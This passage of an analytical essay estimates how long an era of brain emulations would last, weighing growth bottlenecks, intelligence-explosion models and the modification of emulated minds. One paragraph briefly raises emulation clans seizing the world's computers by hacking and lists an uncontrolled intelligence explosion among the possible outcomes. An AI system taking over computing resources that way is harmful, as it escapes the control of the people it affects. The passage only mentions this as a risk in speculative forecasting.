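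Korinek and Suh show that an input in fixed supply eventually stops growth if technology stays the same. In their example, the input has a weight of 10 per cent in production. With that weight, output per unit of capital halves over ten doublings of the capital stock, and those doublings take nearly 50 per cent longer than they would without the fixed input. The era would last considerably longer, but growth would continue throughout.

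The tasks that emulations do badly could matter more. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. That is only 4.3 doublings. Seven to ten doublings would require a human share between one task in 128 and one in 1,024, unless engineers automated the remaining tasks along the way.

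Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. A complicated process can go no faster than its slowest part, so even free software would do little for an economy in which software is about 2 per cent of spending. This is a good objection to technologies that make one input cheap, but emulations would make nearly all labour cheap, so the slowest part would have to be something else.

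Physical skill is the most likely bottleneck for other kinds of AI. Computers have long found perception and movement harder than calculation, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can't do some essential physical task at any price, the economy will keep needing human workers however much computing power it has. Emulations are less exposed to this problem because a copied brain already knows how to tie a knot or walk across rubble, though it would still need a body with good enough hands.

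### From robots to emulations

The robot models leave out some costs of emulation. Binder assumes that a computer doing a quadrillion operations a second can match a human brain. An emulation might need far more operations, because it has to reproduce the brain's cells as well as perform its tasks. If computing needs and the price of robots were both ten times higher, his basic doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. If an emulation needed 1,000 times as much computing, its hardware would cost about $14 million at his prices, while a worker paid $30 an hour around the clock would earn about $260,000 a year. Employers would keep hiring humans, and the era would not start until computers became much cheaper.

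Some of the faster growth in Binder's third part comes from removing offices, staff lunches and personnel departments. Emulations could do without lunch and meet in virtual offices, but they would still need managers and rest. Hanson estimates that breaks would take about a tenth of the working day. Employers could avoid most sleep by restoring a rested copy each morning, so the time lost to rest would probably be modest.

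Saving is less certain. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines breakaway as the point at which savings from capital and artificial labour can pay for further automation without drawing on human wages. Emulations that earned little more than the cost of their hardware could save almost nothing, so the money would have to come from the owners of capital, who would be mostly human at first. Binder calculates that if the owners consumed half of output, the economy would double every 20 months, and seven to ten doublings would take 12 to 17 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argues that the world's wealth would limit investment in a fast-growing economy more than people's impatience would. That is plausible when returns are so high, but it assumes that owners are free to reinvest and choose to.

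Most of these estimates hold technology fixed or let it improve steadily, while Davidson and Hadshar let it improve with production. Based on past learning curves, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would take 2 to 6 years. That is close to Hanson's estimate, but it doesn't require monthly doubling at the start. But they say the first doubling is likely to take "a few years" in practice. If it took three, ten doublings would take 6 to 17 years.

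## Could emulated researchers end the era within weeks?

Factories and power stations limit how fast an emulation economy can grow, but software research needs little more than minds and computers, which an emulation project would already have. The project's researchers might therefore finish the work that ends the era long before the economy had doubled ten times.

Emulated researchers could work on more efficient emulation software, which would let the same computers run more people, or on non-emulation AI that can do all human work. More efficient software wouldn't end the era, because the extra workers would still have human minds, but those workers could include the researchers who build the AI.

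### Making emulations cheaper

Hanson and Shulman set out opposing views of emulation software on the same day in November 2008, in blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for AI that improves itself very quickly, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects and Hanson doubts.)

Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom* describes a race to produce the first brain emulation. Dozens of groups enter once a billion dollars buys a 1 per cent chance of success, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one of them produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, though perhaps too expensive to employ. Rival projects then attract much more money. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

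The leader must next cut costs by simplifying the emulation and checking that it stays sane. Hanson expects it to be easy to cut costs by several factors of ten, with later savings coming slowly, mostly from many small improvements. Winning regulatory approval and finding customers might take months or years. The economy then settles into a faster rate of growth.

Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, starts when an emulated engineer first costs less than a human one. From then on, the project can copy its own engineers instead of hiring. They can run fast to learn an unfamiliar field and then split into many copies, so the supply of experts depends only on the supply of computers. Shulman describes this with three quantities:

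- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on emulation design.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Knowledge grows as fast as the researchers work, and their number is hardware times efficiency:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman doesn't say how e depends on s. The simplest choice is a power law, e = s^k, so that doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies the number of researchers per computer by 2^k. This gives three cases.

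- If k is below 1, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the one before. At k = 0.5 it takes 41 per cent longer.
- If k equals 1, knowledge doubles at a steady pace, once every 0.69 ÷ h years.
- If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Starting from a stock s₀, that date comes after s₀^(1−k) ÷ ((k − 1) × h) years, so ten times the hardware brings it ten times sooner.

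Suppose 2,000 people have worked on the project for five years, a total of 10,000 researcher-years, by the time emulated engineers become cheap. The table shows how long further savings would take if nobody duplicated anyone else's work or waited for a test to finish.

| k | Emulated researchers at the start | Time to make emulations 10 times cheaper | Time to make them 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
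| 0.5 | 100,000 | 22 months | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 66 days | 20 years |
| 1 | 100,000 | 84 days | 252 days |
| 1 | 1 million | 8 days | 25 days |
| 1.5 | 100,000 | 39 days | 66 days |
| 1.5 | 1 million | 4 days | 7 days |

A million copies is fewer than Shulman considers possible. He thinks a national government could lend the project enough of the country's server farms to run many millions at once, and that a private project could pay for computers by selling music, games and books online. A large hardware overhang would make either easier.

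Shulman also says that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would bring "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". With a power law, more hardware makes everything happen sooner but doesn't change whether doubling times shorten, stay constant or lengthen. If k is 1, ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time from a month to three days, which would look like an explosion. If k is 0.5, the project gets through its early gains in weeks but still slows down afterwards.

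Duplicated work would slow the project too. Hanson says that, where it has been measured, research progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it. Under that rule, a million emulated researchers would add knowledge 22 times as fast as the original 2,000 did, instead of 500 times. The first doubling of knowledge would take nearly 12 weeks instead of less than four days. For growth to explode, k would have to exceed 2.

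Waiting for tests would probably matter less. Engineers would test a change by running the altered emulation and watching for signs of madness. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year for the emulation takes about nine hours, and each change that saves computation reduces the amount needed for the next test.

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was that a profitable product gives a company wealth, but anyone with wealth can pay for research. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its researchers at cost while its rivals paid the market price. Hanson replied that a researcher used in-house still costs the project whatever a customer would have paid to hire that researcher. The economist James Miller added that a promising rival could borrow all the money it needed.

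These are good reasons to doubt that the first project would keep its lead, but they have little bearing on how quickly emulations would get cheaper. If research is worth more than the income from renting out emulated researchers, the leader will keep its researchers working on it, and so will everyone else. And if the easy savings take only weeks, even the one-year lead Hanson estimates would be long enough to make them.

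Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could cut costs a thousandfold without understanding how a mind works. With that understanding, he thought, they could also upgrade the emulations. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably reproduce far more detail than necessary, so engineers could save a great deal by leaving out the excess. That makes large early savings plausible, but once the software leaves out everything that doesn't affect behaviour, further savings would mostly require redesigning the brain.

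### How well does software research pay?

Economists have since tried to measure how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This return is very close to k. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that it could be high enough for automated AI research to speed itself up without extra computer chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates it at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the example with a million researchers, k = 1.07 would produce an explosion after 52 days, k = 2.52 would produce one in less than three days, and k = 0.45 would not produce one.

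Tadepalli adds a second condition for progress to keep accelerating: AI must keep learning to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to humans will hold up progress. Tadepalli adds it because older models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Recent AI progress seems to meet the second condition by a wider margin than the first, with a return of 3.45 and an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli draws each input at random from its range of uncertainty, both conditions hold 49 per cent of the time.

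An emulated researcher can do every research task the original person could, so an emulation project would meet the second condition from the start. If Tadepalli's efficiency figures also applied to emulation software, the chance of an explosion would be at least 49 per cent. However, emulation engineers have to keep reproducing the same brain, whereas AI developers can switch to a new design, so an explosion in emulation software would probably be short. If efficiency gains ran out at a factor of a thousand, a million researchers with k at 1.07 would reach that limit in about 19 days.

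In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that AI is already accelerating its own development. They multiply the return to research by the extra research effort that a more capable AI makes possible and by the extra capability that better algorithms bring. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating with no additional people or computers.

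They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent, and they reach even that figure by using a fourfold productivity boost reported by Anthropic's engineers, which they think is too high.

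The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. One estimate they list is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still tripled each year, the return to research is about 2, the required gain falls from 15 to 7 per cent, and AI would already have passed the threshold. Tadepalli also finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, with published estimates differing by a factor of about ten.

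The time between improvements also matters. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out promptly, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor. Yudkowsky's equivalent of a prompt neutron is an improvement that an AI can use without building a new chip factory. More efficient emulation software fits that description, since a project could install it on the computers it already had.

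### Emulation as a stage on the way to AI

Cheaper emulations would shorten the era if the extra people built something that replaced them. In a talk presenting joint work with Shulman, Salamon says she expects this to happen. She lists four stable outcomes for the world: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one and human extinction. The list includes neither emulation nor the present state of affairs.

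Fast emulated researchers are only one source of the instability she describes. A clan might take over the world's computers by hacking or by winning in the market, or competition might erode human values. She also points out that the hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience needed for emulation would speed up the development of brain-like AI. That could leave less for the emulations to do.

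In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the later move to AI as a second transition. A world that develops emulation first must still face the arrival of superintelligent AI, so it is exposed to the dangers of both transitions.

These arguments give a good reason to expect the era to end, but they don't show when. Salamon's argument would hold whether emulated researchers needed five weeks or ten years to design AI.

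In the 2008 debate, Shulman suggested a timescale by asking whether Hanson would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month if he were emulated. In this scenario, Hanson could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human. Over the month, the copies would put in about 83 million researcher-years, with each living through about 83 years of work. They would also have emulated brains to experiment on.

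### Hanson's ten months

Hanson has since answered people who think AI would follow emulation within hours. He assumes that AI research advances in step with innovation in general, which in turn advances in step with the economy. He estimates that at past rates, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield. If the economy doubles every 15 years, three centuries contain 20 doublings. If AI is halfway there when emulations arrive, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months if the economy then doubled every month.

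The calculation amounts to a formula:

time to human-level AI = steps left × doublings per step × doubling time

A step is the amount of AI progress that has accompanied one doubling of the economy in the past. Using two centuries instead of three would leave about 7 steps at the halfway point, and using four would leave about 13.

Hanson considers two reasons why a step might not take exactly one doubling. Emulations might help AI research in particular, because researchers could inspect the emulated brain circuits in detail. He compares this to trying to learn programming by reading someone else's tangled code, and doubts that it would even double the relative pace of AI research. Much of the economy's growth might also come from making more emulations, which adds output without adding ideas. If half of growth came from that, each step would take two doublings. The table uses monthly doubling.

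| AI's progress when emulations arrive | Steps left | Half a doubling per step | One doubling per step | Two doublings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 75 per cent | 5 | 2.5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 90 per cent | 2 | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |

The top row is close to the estimate of a year or two from economic history, but both calculations assume that the economy doubles every month. If it doubled every year instead, the figures in the table would be in years rather than months. The forecast is just as sensitive to AI's starting point, since the era would be a fifth as long if AI started 90 per cent complete rather than halfway.

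Hanson expects most emulations to fit a whole career into one doubling of the economy, so by his reckoning even five months would give them at least five subjective centuries.

The weakest part of this argument is the link between AI and the economy. The past decade has shown that one field can advance much faster than the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at leading labs recently grew two- to threefold a year. Tadepalli uses measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show that the length of software task leading AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. World output, by comparison, takes about 20 years to double.

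Hanson expected that slower progress in computer hardware would hold AI back. But investors bought so much hardware that the computing available for AI grew very quickly. They could also buy large amounts of hardware to run emulated researchers, if extra researchers were useful enough.

### A hundred billion times as much research

Hanson also addresses a calculation that implies the era would end almost immediately. In it, a million AI researchers are each 100 times as good as the average and run at a million times human speed. If about a thousand average researchers have worked on AI at any one time, the new team would do research 100 billion times as fast, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

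He replies that such a team would be far too expensive, costing as much as a trillion human-speed emulations. An economy that started with ten billion would have to double nearly seven times to afford the team, even if it paid for nothing else.

This rules out the figure of a tenth of a second, but a much cheaper team would still be alarming. If one emulation in a thousand worked on AI, the team would number ten million, 10,000 times the old research force. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, they would finish the remaining 150 years of work, half of Hanson's three centuries, in five and a half days.

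Hanson also doubts that anyone could assemble a team of researchers who are each 100 times better than average. Some scientists publish vastly more than others, but much of that difference is luck, and a young copy of a star assigned to a new problem might do nothing special. He is probably right about copying people based on their past publications. But emulations would make it easy to try many people on the same problem and copy whoever did best. The estimate of five and a half days doesn't depend on the factor of 100, because it already assumes researchers of average quality.

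His third reply is that other fields could hire fast researchers too. If innovation sped up almost everywhere, AI would gain only modestly on the rest of the economy. But this wouldn't lengthen the era in calendar time, since AI could still arrive in days if everything else also sped up. AI research could also outpace economic growth, because a new algorithm can run on existing computers without new factories and power stations. Each step would then take less than one doubling.

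That leaves diminishing returns, which could make the era much longer. Hanson says most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that progress in one field depends on progress in others. He also points out that countries that spend more on research don't grow noticeably faster, which he argues they should if returns were proportional to spending.

The table shows how much depends on how quickly returns diminish. It assumes 10,000 times as many researchers and measures the remaining work in years of progress at Hanson's past rate.

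| Progress rises with the number of researchers to the power of | Increase in progress | Time if AI is 50 per cent complete (150 years left) | Time if AI is 90 per cent complete (30 years left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | 5.5 days | 1 day |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 55 days | 11 days |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 18 months | 110 days |
| 0.25 | 10 times | 15 years | 3 years |

The square root gives 18 months from the halfway point, which again falls within Hanson's year or two. But his evidence for such low returns applies poorly to AI research. National growth rates are a bad measure of what research achieves, because countries that spend little on research can copy those that spend a lot. AI algorithms also come mainly from people who write and test software, whereas most improvements in farming or retailing may come from people doing the job.

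The square root also describes the effect of adding more people who work side by side. Emulations could avoid some duplicated work by running fewer researchers faster, since one person thinking for a thousand years is less likely to repeat work than a thousand people thinking for one year each. Hanson denies that doubling researchers' speed would come close to doubling useful innovation. In AI research, the effect of speed depends largely on how much of the work emulations can do by thinking.

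### Computers for researchers or for experiments

Emulated AI researchers would need computers both to run on and to test their ideas, so every chip running a researcher would be unavailable for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can compensate for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits what even an unlimited number of researchers can achieve.

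The data are 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58. But leading AI models also became much larger. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, each useful experiment became more expensive, and the estimate drops to about zero.

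The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

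Suppose AI companies split their research spending evenly between people and experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.8, an unlimited number of researchers could raise research output at most 16-fold. At 0.5, they could at most double output. Even if progress rose in proportion to research output, 150 years' worth of progress would take at least nine years with an elasticity of 0.8 and 75 years with 0.5, unless the supply of computers grew.

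Research on emulation software would mostly avoid this problem. A human brain doesn't get bigger each year, so a test always involves one brain and gets cheaper as emulation does. So Shulman's feedback loop is more plausible for making emulations cheaper than for building the AI that would replace them.

Emulated researchers might also speed up AI without making it good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Narrow abilities could improve quickly in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while AI remained poor at messier jobs. They also expect some bursts of improvement to run out quickly. Software that runs at half a chip's full efficiency, for instance, can at most double in speed on that chip. An AI that excelled at mathematics and programming would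 put many emulations out of work, but the era would continue as long as other emulations did most of the world's jobs.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) roughly estimates that, once AI has fully automated its own research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would squeeze in more than ten. These years are measured at the recent, rapid pace of AI progress, so each represents far more progress than one of Hanson's years.

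The same paper quotes AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain in software might mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Much of that gain goes into making each researcher more capable, which emulations with unaltered brains couldn't do, so they would have to rely on numbers and speed.

Emulated researchers' speed would be of limited use while an AI system was training. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months. To a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed, a three-month training run would feel like 250 years. Salamon notes that emulations would speed up along with their computers, so computers would never seem to them to get faster.

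If human-level AI needed four generations of models, each trained for three months after the last had finished, the work would take a year however many researchers there were. Eth and Davidson think researchers might be able to avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by finding a design that needs much less training. Otherwise, emulated researchers could end the era within weeks only if AI was already close enough to human level not to need another full training run.

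## How soon would emulations redesign their own minds?

Researchers could start altering emulated brains on the era's first day because the brains would already be running, whereas training a new AI system might take months. In his baseline scenario, Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so researchers can make only tweaks. If he is wrong, minds unlike any human's could take over the work within the economy's first few doublings.

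### Code that runs but resists rewriting

In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to "spaghetti object code". Object code is the machine-readable form of a program, without the notes and structure that help a programmer follow it. In spaghetti code, the parts depend on one another in so many ways that a change in one place causes faults elsewhere. Someone with dozens of old financial programs in this form, all doing similar jobs, could run them easily but would find it very hard to use them to work out a clean, general one. Neuroscientists with dozens of brain scans would face the same problem.

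Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Does Brain Code Differ?* explains why brains are organized differently from software. A programmer who needs a new function can write it in a blank file, with as few links to the rest of the program as possible. Evolution had to fit new abilities into circuits that already had other uses, because brain tissue takes up space and energy. The resulting brain is well integrated, copes with local damage and handles broad problems better than any program Hanson knew of. But its connections are dense everywhere, and it mixes memory with processing and learning with doing, which engineers keep separate.

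Hanson also thinks that large programs "rot", becoming more fragile each time someone adapts them, and he still defended this view in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (Filiatrault 2025). He expects individual minds to decay similarly, so an emulation would fall behind younger ones after a few subjective centuries. Its employer could switch to a younger copy, which removes one reason to learn how to repair an old mind.

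On the mailing list, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that the brain builds itself from a few principles, with experience supplying the detail. If so, researchers would need to learn only those principles. As evidence that the brain has separable parts, he cites devices that use a few hundred electrodes and some software to move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson replied that one such result doesn't show brains to be more modular than ordinary software. He is right that moving a limb is weak evidence about judgement or reasoning, but he has no direct evidence that those are too tangled to separate. A review of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor lists the difficulty of understanding intelligence among the book's most uncertain assumptions.

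The length of the era depends heavily on how long emulations would take to redesign their own minds. For the era to last a year or two, redesign must take researchers running at 1,000 times human speed at least one or two thousand subjective years. Brain research would gain more from speed than most sciences, because experiments on an emulated brain speed up along with the experimenter. Neuroscientists have known since the late 1880s that the brain consists of separate cells, and at that speed all their work since then would take about seven weeks.

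### Trial and error on copies

Engineers might be able to improve minds without understanding them. Shulman describes a method that works like selective breeding. A project makes thousands or millions of copies of one emulation and gives different groups different training, or alters their software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. It tests them all, uses the best performers as templates for the next round and deletes the rest. Shulman expects most software changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive.

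The table shows how long trials would take at 1,000 times human speed if each round started as soon as the last one finished.

| Subjective length of trial | Calendar time | Rounds in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86 seconds | 365,000 |
| 30 days | 43 minutes | 12,000 |
| 1 year | 9 hours | 1,000 |
| 20 years | 7 days | 50 |
| 50 years | 18 days | 20 |

Engineers could complete 233 month-long rounds in a week. If each raised productivity by 1 per cent, workers would end the week ten times as productive. Progress that steady is unlikely, partly because small gains are hard to measure. Suppose chance alone makes the monthly output of identical copies vary by 20 per cent. Engineers would then need about 6,300 copies of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent gain at the usual standard of significance. Even then, about 25 of every 1,000 useless alterations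 would look beneficial by luck. Starting every copy from the same saved state would reduce the variation, but the copies would still diverge during the month.

Limited hardware would slow the search further. Testing 1,000 alterations in this way takes 6.3 million copies, and running them at 1,000 times human speed would take as much computing power as running 6.3 billion emulations at human speed. A project with enough computers for 100 million human-speed emulations would need about two days for the round instead of 43 minutes. It could save much of that time by dropping any version that went mad in the first few subjective days. Testing far more alterations would add little. If their effects follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million is 4.9, so testing a thousand times as many increases the winner's lead over the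 average by only about half.

A trial also selects for whatever it measures. Engineers can score typing or programming within a month, but the quality of a manager's decisions may not be clear for years. Running emulations faster can't much shorten trials that involve physical work or customers at human speed.

Sotala (2012) warns in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that some changes might cause problems that only appear later. Testing each round of changes for harm over 20 subjective years would take a week. But in Hanson's scenario short-lived copies would do most of the work, and a tweak that causes madness after a month would not harm a copy that runs for only a few hours. Employers might not wait for long trials anyway. Shulman points out that when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage of emulations outbid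 the others for computers. Competition could therefore force everyone to adopt a tweak that raises output, even at some risk of insanity or changed values.

The search would also run out of easy improvements. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers whether human minds are at a local maximum, with no easy path to greater intelligence, but finds this unlikely. A local maximum would hinder trial and error, which moves in small steps, more than it would hinder a designer who could start from a different design. Evolution has already tested a huge number of small changes to brains, but only in brains that could fit through a birth canal and survive on a forager's diet. Emulations don't have those limits, so the first gains would probably come from changes that biology ruled out, such as enlarging a useful region.

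Later gains might be much smaller. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series in which a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However long that series continued, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. But many tiny gains can add up. If Hanson's 1,000 useful tweaks each added a tenth of one per cent and none interfered with another, they would make a worker 2.7 times as productive.

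A successful search would certainly make money. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog imagines a version of a worker that does the same job with 10 per cent less computing. If its developers charged 5 per cent of its wages, it could take over a whole industry and earn them money until someone found a better version. But Shulman argues that because every copy sold contains the improvement, thieves would have a stronger motive to pirate it than they have ever had with software. That would discourage long and expensive trials, though probably not cheap ones.

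### Would competition strip minds down?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, thinks tweaks could remove most of what makes emulations human. He expects many of these tweaks to work like psychiatric drugs, but more strongly and precisely. An emulation has no body to suffer side effects, and engineers could apply a drug's effect to one small part of the brain and reload a backup if anything went wrong.

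Hanson writes in his book that emulations might suppress their sexual desire to save time and attention, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does this, and he expects it to happen about ten minutes into the era, which is a subjective week at 1,000 times human speed. He thinks the next step would be a permanent, selective stimulant that left workers unable to let their minds drift. Finally, employers might control their workers' reward centres directly, so that nobody wanted to think about anything except the task in hand. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between such a world and what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which automated companies trade with one another without any people involved.

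In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the traits Alexander expects to disappear are useful. People who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who also build alliances, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Because these traits helped our ancestors compete, Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to discard them. He cites Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long, careful essays and would probably not achieve more if drugs stopped his mind from wandering.

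Whether Alexander or Hanson is right depends on how long a worker lasts. The review quotes Hanson's estimate that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute. A copy made for a one-hour task would lose about 6 per cent by the end, so it would hardly need a break. It would also have little use for alliances or new opportunities. Alexander's prediction is plausible for copies like that. Hanson's reply is stronger for managers, negotiators and the longer-lived originals from which the short-lived copies split. An employer could keep the original intact and apply the stimulant only to its copies, and minds that couldn't daydream might then do most of the work.

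In a later Overcoming Bias post, *How Human Are Meditators?*, Hanson identifies the default mode network, a set of brain regions active when the mind wanders, as the system engineers would probably reduce to prevent daydreaming. Experienced meditators tend to have less of this activity and are still plainly human, so this tweak alone wouldn't end the era. Hanson says only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive early in the era, and he offers no assurances about the long term.

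### Selling off the mind in parts

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes a more radical change than stripping out distractions, in which researchers learn to separate an emulation's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Emulations then find it cheaper to hire modules for arithmetic, language and even decisions about their personal lives than to do this work themselves. Those who insist on doing everything themselves lose business to those who don't. Bostrom calls the emulations that hire modules mindless outsourcers, because a world of such modules might contain nobody who was conscious.

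Bostrom also describes a milder outcome in which workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive drudgery. He doubts that humour and art would survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, because emulations don't need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do.

Bostrom presents all this only as a possibility. Modules might work well only with other modules fitted to them, in which case the most efficient bundle could be about the size of a human mind. Hanson's tangled brain would be an extreme case, since a module with connections everywhere can't be cleanly separated from the rest. Hanson instead expects ordinary software to handle narrow, detailed tasks and brains to handle those that need a wide view. People already divide work this way when they use a calculator, and it wouldn't end the era. But Bostrom rightly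 notes that human-type minds may be the best design only under the limits of human biology. Emulations could send far more data between brains than speech allows, so the best place to divide the work might change.

Sotala considers additions to a mind as well as removals. A self-modifying mind might give itself a new sense for computer code that let it recognise when two differently written programs carry out the same procedure, as easily as people recognise that an object is blue in yellow light. A module good at designing other modules would be especially valuable. Sotala expects all this to be harder for emulations than for AI designed to be easy to modify.

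Redesigning an emulation could reduce the computing it needs far more than tweaking it could. Sotala cites a technical roadmap that estimates emulating a brain at human speed would most likely take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second. Bostrom had earlier estimated that running a mind of human ability would take 10^14. If both are right, a good enough design could do an emulation's work with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, though part of that reduction would come from leaving out unnecessary detail.

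### Which changes would end the era?

Employers could change the working population by choosing whom to copy, by tweaking the copies or by redesigning them.

| Method | What it requires | Calendar time at 1,000 times speed | Effect on the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to copy | Scans of suitable people | Almost none | The era continues |
| Tweaks | Trials on copies | Hours for one tweak, weeks or more for hundreds | The era continues unless the tweaks add up to an inhuman mind |
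| Redesign | Knowing how the brain's parts produce its abilities | Five weeks for a century of research, a year for a millennium | The era ends once redesigned minds do most of the work |

Choosing whom to copy could produce a very strange population without ending the era. Hanson expects typical emulations to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic gold medallists and to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, but such people already exist.

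Tweaks are harder to classify, because each one may stay within the human range while the combination doesn't. Suppose each tweak moves one trait to a level found in one person in a hundred, and the traits are independent. A mind with six such tweaks would be one in a trillion, and a trillion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. A worker with no sexual desire, no stray thoughts and no need for company might resemble a devoted monk. If an employer also controlled what that worker could enjoy, the worker's motives would no longer be like any human's. The era would be over if such minds did most of the work. Alexander's scenario could therefore end the era without redesign.

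The era would end once altered minds had taken over most of the work, even if ten billion unaltered emulations lived on comfortably. Bostrom distinguishes between a group that dies out and one that keeps its numbers while its share of the world shrinks. He adds that in a world of emulations the long run "may actually be quite short", because they can reproduce so quickly.

Some emulations would try to preserve their original selves. Bostrom suggests that someone planning a change could appoint an unaltered copy as overseer, with the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly. This would protect those who wanted the safeguard, but competitors who skipped it might work more cheaply.

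### How much must researchers understand first?

How soon emulations could redesign their own minds depends on how much neuroscientists know when the first emulation works. Hanson told Horgan that, to build an emulation, people need to understand only the individual types of cell. If he was right, the era could begin before anyone understands the brain's larger organisation.

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias doubts that researchers could stay so ignorant of how the mind works. Simulating every detail would require a huge amount of computing power, so they would take shortcuts, and they would need at least a moderate grasp of the mind to know which shortcuts are safe. The same knowledge could help them design AI or train an emulation from infancy for a single job. This argument is strongest if computers are the last of the three technologies to be ready, because a project short of hardware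 would have to leave out detail it doesn't need. If cell models come last, researchers may have enough computing power to copy everything while understanding very little, though they would also have far more hardware for trials on copies.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that extracting some of the brain's capabilities is much easier than emulating all of it. By the time researchers could emulate a whole brain, they might understand several of its parts well enough to improve them. Sotala mentions work on devices that replace the hippocampus, which forms memories, and the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. If people learn to replace parts before they can copy the whole, they could redesign a few parts of the first emulations right away.

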